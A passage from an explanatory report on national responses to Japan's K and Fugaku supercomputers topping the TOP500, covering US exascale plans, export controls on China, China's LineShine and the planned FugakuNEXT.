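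RIKEN reached 10 petaflop/s in November 2011, the date the cancelled 11 billion yen was meant to secure. Akinori Yonezawa, a co-director of the RIKEN institute that ran K, called this paradoxical. In *World's Most Powerful Computer* (2011), he wrote that supplementary budgets had restored the project's funding, but the planned total stayed close to the reduced figure. The ministry had apparently overestimated what the earlier date would cost. K did not need 10 petaflop/s to lead in 2011, since about a quarter of that was enough to match Tianhe-1A.

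Sequoia, an American machine, replaced K in first place in June 2012. RIKEN opened K for general shared use that September, so most outside researchers never used it while it was the world's fastest.

### First place in the Japanese debate

Noyori used the June 2011 result to answer the panel. "After all, we must aim for the top in research," he told reporters, according to AFP's *Japanese supercomputer becomes world's fastest (Update)* (2011). He also said K's large lead proved that Japanese industrial technology "remains sound". That reassurance mattered more than usual because an earthquake and tsunami had devastated north-eastern Japan in March and disrupted the supply of parts. The government's evaluators later praised K for encouraging the public during the recovery.

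Yonezawa was more cautious. He considered supercomputers a sign of national strength because building one requires skill in many technologies. But he warned that the ranking mostly tested hardware and that winning did not guarantee advances in science or medicine. He wanted Japan to prove itself in software, which he called one of its long-standing weaknesses.

K still faced scrutiny after taking first place. Two days after RIKEN announced the 10.51-petaflop/s result, nine of the 14 members of a parliamentary subcommittee asked for MEXT's budget requests for K and other technologies to be cut or reviewed, according to The Japan Times' *Diet panel members seek supercomputer budget cuts* (2011). The 2013 evaluators accepted part of the original complaint, finding that the project's leaders had not explained its purpose and progress well enough to the public.

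MEXT went ahead with both the shared network and a successor to K. The idea of a successor predated K's first place. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, an outside expert who reviewed the ministry's budget request for 2011 urged it to start designing the next machine as soon as possible, since K had taken seven years and would soon age. First place probably made a successor easier to justify, and the evaluators of 2013 recommended that Japan keep building supercomputers to retain the skills it had gained.

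By October 2013 the ministry had a proposal for an exascale machine, able to perform at least an exaflop/s. The main target was speed on scientific programs. Some, including simulations of drug molecules and earthquake waves, were to run 100 times as fast as on K, according to MEXT's *「エクサスケール・スーパーコンピュータ開発プロジェクト」評価検討会（第2回）資料* (2013). The ministry expected others, such as heart simulations and forecasts of sudden downpours, to run ten to several tens of times as fast. The machine could use 30 to 40 megawatts, compared with K's 12.7, so it would have to do 32 to 42 times as much work per watt to reach the 100-fold target. The project eventually produced Fugaku.

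### The American reaction was mostly to China

Tianhe-1A, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Tianjin, combined 14,336 Intel processors with 7,168 Nvidia graphics processors and a smaller number of Chinese-made chips. American politicians noticed its lead immediately.

On 6 December President Barack Obama told an audience at a North Carolina college that "China has the fastest trains and the fastest supercomputers in the world", according to an Associated Press report in the Lincoln Daily News (2010). In his State of the Union address on 25 January 2011, he said that investment in research had made China home to "the world's fastest computer". He also declared "our generation's 'Sputnik' moment", the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported. Dongarra had made the Sputnik comparison in 2002 about a single Japanese computer, while Obama applied it to American research and education in general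 and used the Chinese machine as one of several examples.

Twelve senators went further in a letter to Obama. They cited Tianhe-1A, warned that "the race is on" to build exascale computers, and asked for funding, according to *Supercomputing's Exaflop Target* in Communications of the ACM. The letter is good evidence that Tianhe-1A helped supporters of exascale computing argue for money, but much weaker evidence that the machine gave the DOE the idea.

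In December 2010, however, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology warned that concentrating on the rankings could "crowd out" basic research in computer science and engineering. Dongarra also wanted people to see the rankings in a wider context, and said that exascale machines would need major changes in software. The US government nevertheless hoped to reach an exaflop/s by 2020. Its first machine to do so on the TOP500, Frontier, arrived in 2022.

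K had not yet appeared on the list when Obama spoke, the senators' letter drew on the Chinese machine, and the advisers issued their warning six months before K's debut. The DOE's plans for Mira, a 10-petaflop/s computer at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, also predated K's debut. When the department announced Mira in February 2011, it expected the machine to be the world's fastest by a comfortable margin, according to Route Fifty's *US supercomputers trail machines in Japan, China*. K upset that expectation, but there is no sign that the DOE changed Mira in response. The department's plans for exascale systems, which it still had in November 2011, were also under discussion by the time K took the lead.

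China probably caused more concern than Japan because it was rising so quickly. It had 62 systems on the June 2011 list, up from 42 six months earlier, while Japan still had 26. Dongarra said he had not seen any other country develop its own components so quickly. The size of China's lead does not explain the concern, since Tianhe-1A was about one and a half times as fast as Jaguar, the leading American machine, while K was more than four times as fast.

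## How did governments respond to Fugaku's lead in 2020 and 2021?

Fugaku took first place on the TOP500 in June 2020, at nearly three times the speed of the best American machine, and also led three other supercomputer rankings. Its lead probably had little effect on American policy, because the US Department of Energy (DOE) had already ordered computers more than twice as fast as Fugaku. American officials worried more about China, and in 2021 they put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations under export controls. When China's LineShine took first place in 2026, Chinese state media presented it as proof that those controls had failed. Japan began discussing a successor while Fugaku was still in the lead. RIKEN is now designing it with Fujitsu and the American chipmaker Nvidia, and aims for a record in AI computing rather than a place on the TOP500.

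### The race to exascale

Chinese computers led every TOP500 list from June 2013 to November 2017. In 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to four Chinese supercomputing centres connected with Tianhe-2, which then led the list, according to *Chinese supercomputer returns to the world's top spot, sending multiple signals* (2026), an editorial in the state-run Global Times. Sunway TaihuLight, the next Chinese computer to lead the list, used only Chinese processors. It appeared in June 2016, so its designers had probably begun work on the chips before the restrictions.

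In July 2015 President Obama created the National Strategic Computing Initiative, which made an exascale computer a national goal. The DOE's Exascale Computing Project began preparing software and hardware the following year. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, returned the United States to first place in June 2018.

A month later, *A Tightening Exascale Race Reveals Underlying Forces Shaping Supercomputing* (Feldman, 2018) reported that the United States, China and Japan all expected to switch on their first exascale machines in 2021. China was comparing three designs, all with processors made by Chinese companies. Feldman thought the leading users were too attached to the "artificial milestone" of exascale, and doubted that governments would have risked such untested technology without economic nationalism.

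### What RIKEN and Fujitsu built

The idea for Fugaku dates from about 2010, and the project officially began in 2014. Fujitsu's 2020 brochure lists four aims: power efficiency, computing ability, ease of use and scientific results. The project also kept its 2013 target of running some programs 100 times as fast as on K. First place on the TOP500 was not one of the four aims, whereas the K project had explicitly aimed to top the list in a specific month.

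Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, each with one A64FX processor, which Fujitsu designed for the machine. The processor uses the instruction set of Arm, a British company whose technology is used in billions of smartphones. Its 48 cores use vector instructions, as the Earth Simulator's processors did, instead of relying on a separate graphics processor (GPU).

Programmers usually have to pick out the parts of a program that a GPU should run. Torsten Hoefler, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, said in Communications of the ACM's *Fugaku Takes the Lead* that they don't have to do this on Fugaku. Fujitsu also put fast memory in the same package as each processor, because RIKEN's studies had found that many programs depended on it. Fugaku performed 14.67 billion operations per second per watt, almost the same as Summit, which relied on GPUs.

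*Japanese Supercomputer Is Crowned World's Speediest* (Clark, 2020) reports that Fugaku and its related technology cost about $1 billion over six years, compared with $600 million for each of the largest planned American systems. These sums aren't directly comparable, because Japan paid to develop a new processor, while the American machines used chips whose makers could recover some of their costs from other customers. Even so, Fugaku was expensive for its speed. Frontier, one of the planned American machines, reached 2.5 times Fugaku's best Linpack result two years later.

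### Four rankings at once

Fugaku reached 415.5 petaflop/s in June 2020, 2.8 times Summit's speed. RIKEN added the remaining nodes and raised the figure to 442 petaflop/s in November. Fugaku also led three other rankings. The table gives TOP500's November 2020 results, except for the Graph500 figures, which RIKEN's *Japan's Fugaku gains title as world's fastest supercomputer* (2020) reported in June.

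| Benchmark | Fugaku | Nearest rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linpack | 442 petaflop/s | Summit, 148.8 | 3.0 |
| HPCG | 16.0 petaflop/s | Summit, 2.93 | 5.5 |
| HPL-AI | 2.0 exaflop/s | Summit, 0.55 | 3.6 |
| Graph500 | 70,980 billion links per second | Sunway TaihuLight, 23,756 | 3.0 |

Fugaku was the first computer to pass an exaflop/s on HPL-AI, a lower-precision benchmark now called HPL-MxP. Some people therefore called it the first exascale machine, although it reached less than half that speed on Linpack. On Graph500, which measures how quickly a computer can follow the links in a huge network, Fugaku searched a network of 1.1 trillion points and 17.6 trillion links in about a quarter of a second. It was the first machine to lead the TOP500, HPCG and Graph500 at the same time.

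"Our intention was never to build a machine that only beat the benchmarks," said Satoshi Matsuoka, director of RIKEN's computing centre, when he accepted the TOP500 award. Fugaku's results support him, since its lead was largest on HPCG, a benchmark that depends on memory. A team that cared only about Linpack could have spent less on memory.

Fugaku's makers still valued the ranking. They ran Linpack on 96 percent of the nodes within about a month of the last delivery, well before the machine opened for general use. Fujitsu executive Naoki Shinjo said he was "particularly proud" that they had managed this during the Covid-19 crisis.

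The pandemic also let RIKEN show immediately how Fugaku could help ordinary people, a question that had troubled K's defenders in 2009. Researchers were already using the unfinished machine to study tests and treatments for Covid-19 and to simulate the spread of the virus. RIKEN included this work in its announcement of the ranking, and the New York Times mentioned it near the top of its report. Four years later, according to a report published by Japan's Cabinet Office, a MEXT committee still cited the Covid-19 research, along with work on torrential rain and earthquakes, before making the case for a successor.

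Fugaku began full operation in March 2021, more than a year before it lost first place, so outside researchers could use it while it was the world's fastest computer. Most had been unable to use K while it held that position.

### The American reaction

Horst Simon, a deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and one of the TOP500's compilers, called Fugaku "very remarkable, very admirable". He added that it might not lead for long, because the US Department of Energy was about to install faster machines and China would probably advance too.

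According to Nextgov's *Where America Rates in the Latest Leading Supercomputer Rankings*, the United States was building three exascale computers by November 2020: Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory, Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Livermore. Jack Dongarra, who had coined the word "Computenik" in 2002, told Nextgov that first place was "sort of like a trophy on a mantel". He still wanted American scientists to have the best computers, and was confident the United States would catch up.

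The DOE had planned Aurora as an exascale machine for 2021 at least two years before Fugaku appeared on the list, so Fugaku cannot have prompted that decision. Fugaku may have made the spending easier to defend. The United States also had less reason for alarm than in 2002, when civilian scientists had no American machine comparable to the Earth Simulator. In 2020 they could apply to use Summit, and Frontier was due to follow at the same laboratory.

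Delays to the American machines helped Fugaku stay in front. Aurora depended on Intel processors, and Feldman had warned in 2018 that Intel's manufacturing problems put the machine at risk. Intel announced further problems in the summer of 2020, and the DOE said Frontier might be ready first. Dongarra expected Frontier to appear on the list in June or November 2021. It arrived in June 2022, at 1.10 exaflop/s. If it had appeared in November 2021, Fugaku would have led three lists instead of four.

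### Export controls and China's missing machines

The US government took stronger action against China than in response to Japan's lead. In 2019 it restricted exports to Sugon, a Chinese manufacturer, and to organisations behind the Sunway machines. In April 2021 it extended the restrictions to seven more Chinese companies and government laboratories, including the Shenzhen centre that now runs LineShine. Commerce Department officials linked all seven to China's effort to build the first exascale computer, according to the news report *Biden administration slaps export controls on Chinese firms*. They said the seven were helping to build supercomputers for developing nuclear and other advanced weapons.

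In October 2022 the department introduced much broader rules on advanced chips. The rules, as quoted by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, aimed to limit China's ability to develop AI and "supercomputer" capabilities for uses that threatened American security. The stated reason for both measures was China's military use of computers, not Fugaku's rank.

China had meanwhile stopped reporting its largest new machines. Its systems on the list fell from 212 in November 2020 to 186 in June 2021, and TOP500's *Fugaku Holds Top Spot, Exascale Remains Elusive* gave no definite explanation. Dongarra had expected a Chinese exascale computer on the June list. He told insideHPC, for *Fugaku Stays on Top of Top500 Supercomputer List*, that there were rumours of at least one, and guessed that China was holding back for political reasons.

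Better evidence came in November 2021, when a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize for a simulation on a new Sunway supercomputer that was not on the list. The simulation ran at more than an exaflop/s, but with less precise numbers than Linpack requires. This proves that China had withheld a very powerful machine, which could well have beaten Fugaku's 0.44 exaflop/s on Linpack but may not have passed an exaflop/s. On the last of the four lists it led, Fugaku was therefore first among the machines submitted, but perhaps not first in the world.

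### FugakuNEXT

Advisers to MEXT concluded in August 2021, while Fugaku was still first, that Japan would need another flagship computer. The ministry began a formal study a year later, according to RIKEN's *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System "FugakuNEXT"* (2026). Frontier had taken the lead by then, which gave officials another argument for a machine already under discussion.

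In September 2024 MEXT sent Japan's Cabinet Office a briefing that described Fugaku's "international standing" as fourth on the TOP500 and first on HPCG and Graph500. The ministry's reasons for a successor included faster foreign machines and growing demand for AI computing. Matsuoka (2024) also pointed to Frontier and other American exascale machines in a presentation to the ministry, *次世代計算基盤（富岳NEXT） の推進について*.

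Matsuoka acknowledged that engineers had designed Fugaku around a limited set of programs, which made its performance on others less dependable. He also acknowledged that they had fixed its main features before telling most users what their programs would need to run well. Japan had lost computing capacity between RIKEN's shutdown of K in 2019 and the start of Fugaku. MEXT therefore wants almost no gap between Fugaku and the next machine, which is due to start operating around 2030.

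RIKEN (2025) announced its partners for FugakuNEXT in August 2025. Fujitsu leads the design of the overall system and its main processor, Nvidia designs the GPUs, and RIKEN leads the software work. Japan has not used GPUs in a flagship computer before. RIKEN will also work with the DOE on software and performance testing. The figures in the following table are from Matsuoka (2025), *RIKEN launches international initiative with Fujitsu and NVIDIA for "FugakuNEXT" development*.

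| | K computer | Fugaku | FugakuNEXT (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit speed | 10.6 petaflop/s | 442 petaflop/s | over 2,600 petaflop/s |
| Memory bandwidth (petabytes per second) | 5.64 | 163 | over 800 |
| AI speed, at lower precision | not supported | 2.0 exaflop/s | over 600 exaflop/s |

The AI figures exaggerate the improvement. Fugaku's figure is a benchmark result, while the target is a theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers, and half of that speed comes from counting multiplications by zero that the chips skip. RIKEN calls the planned machine "zetta-scale", although a zettaflop/s is 1,000 exaflop/s. The term also refers only to AI arithmetic, as Data Center Dynamics pointed out, not to the 64-bit arithmetic used in Linpack.

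RIKEN hopes to run some programs up to 100 times as fast as on Fugaku, within about the same 40-megawatt design limit. Hardware should make them just over five times as fast, and the remaining factor of ten to twenty must come from software. One method, the Ozaki scheme, combines many low-precision calculations into a high-precision result. Another replaces part of a simulation with an AI model trained to approximate it. Scientists who cannot accept such approximations will gain much less. MEXT set a more modest requirement in June 2024. According to the ministry's summary, existing simulations should run five to ten times as fast.

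Neither RIKEN's announcement nor Matsuoka's slides set a TOP500 position as a target. The 64-bit goal also makes first place unlikely. If FugakuNEXT had a peak of 2.6 exaflop/s and matched Fugaku's 82 percent efficiency on Linpack, it would reach about 2.1 exaflop/s in 2030, slightly less than LineShine reached in 2026. RIKEN still aims to be first, but on a different measure, "the world's first zetta-scale performance in AI", according to its *FugakuNEXT*.

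Notebookcheck puts the development budget at about 110 billion yen ($740 million), almost the same in yen as K's final cost. Tom's Hardware expects a cost of more than $750 million.

RIKEN calls its strategy "Made with Japan". Matsuoka and Masaaki Kondo (2026), in *"Made with Japan" による「富岳NEXT」開発の推進*, told a MEXT committee that Fujitsu was one of the few companies able to design advanced server processors, but that Japan depended on foreign suppliers for AI models and cloud software. In 2024, Japan spent about 6.7 trillion yen more on foreign digital services than it earned from selling its own abroad, a gap known as the "digital deficit". Matsuoka and Kondo want Japan to work with allies and control a few technologies that others cannot do without.

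An American company and the DOE are now helping Japan to build a supercomputer, whereas in 2009 Japanese computing researchers defended K partly by warning against reliance on foreign suppliers. The American position has changed too, since the United States imposed heavy duties on NEC's supercomputers in 1997.

Until the new machine is ready, Japan depends heavily on Fugaku. RIKEN suspended it in November 2026 after detecting unauthorised access, and had no date for its return when the incident became public, according to Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026).

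### The reception of LineShine

LineShine's first place in June 2026 revived the debate over export controls. *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua, called the result a "resounding rebuke" to those who had tried to hold China back and argued that sanctions had forced Chinese engineers to invent a better design. Global Times incorrectly claimed that no country had previously built the world's top supercomputer without relying on AMD, Intel or Nvidia. Fugaku had used Fujitsu's processors, and TaihuLight had used Chinese ones.

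The controls failed to stop China from building the machine, but there is less evidence that they caused its design. Work on the hardware started in 2023, soon after the broad American rules of October 2022, which fits Xinhua's account. But Chinese engineers had already used their own processors in TaihuLight in 2016, and by 2018 they planned to do the same in all three of their exascale designs.

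It is also uncertain whether LineShine is wholly Chinese. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, describes a custom Chinese processor but notes that its manufacturer and production process are undisclosed. The processor uses Arm's instruction set, with vector units and fast memory in the same package. LineShine is therefore closer to Fugaku in design than FugakuNEXT will be.

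Dongarra, who had inspected LineShine in Shenzhen, partly agreed with the Chinese commentators. He said China could develop technology "as good as – or maybe even better than" existing technology despite the controls (Ling, 2026, *China's LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings*). He told The New York Times, "They upped us by developing a system that is not reliant on GPUs" (*China Takes Supercomputer Crown From U.S. for First Time Since 2017*, 2026).

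Andrew Rohl, of Australia's National Computational Infrastructure, was more cautious. He said the benchmark mainly tested traditional scientific computing and might not reflect AI performance, according to China Money Network's *China's LineShine Surpasses El Capitan in Global Supercomputer Rankings* (2026).

Supporters of the controls judge them more by their effect on AI chips than on supercomputers. Twelve days before the ranking appeared, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that China's best AI chips were much less capable than American ones and were falling further behind, largely because of the controls. LineShine's ranking doesn't contradict this, because one very large machine can rank first on Linpack even if each of its chips is weaker than an American GPU. LineShine ranked only fourth on the benchmark closest to AI work.

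*Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, included no reaction from American officials. Fox Business' *Computer wars heat up as Chinese supercomputer tops all US machines* (2026) also included none, but it noted that President Trump had signed an order on quantum computing the day before. The order came too early to be a response to the published ranking.
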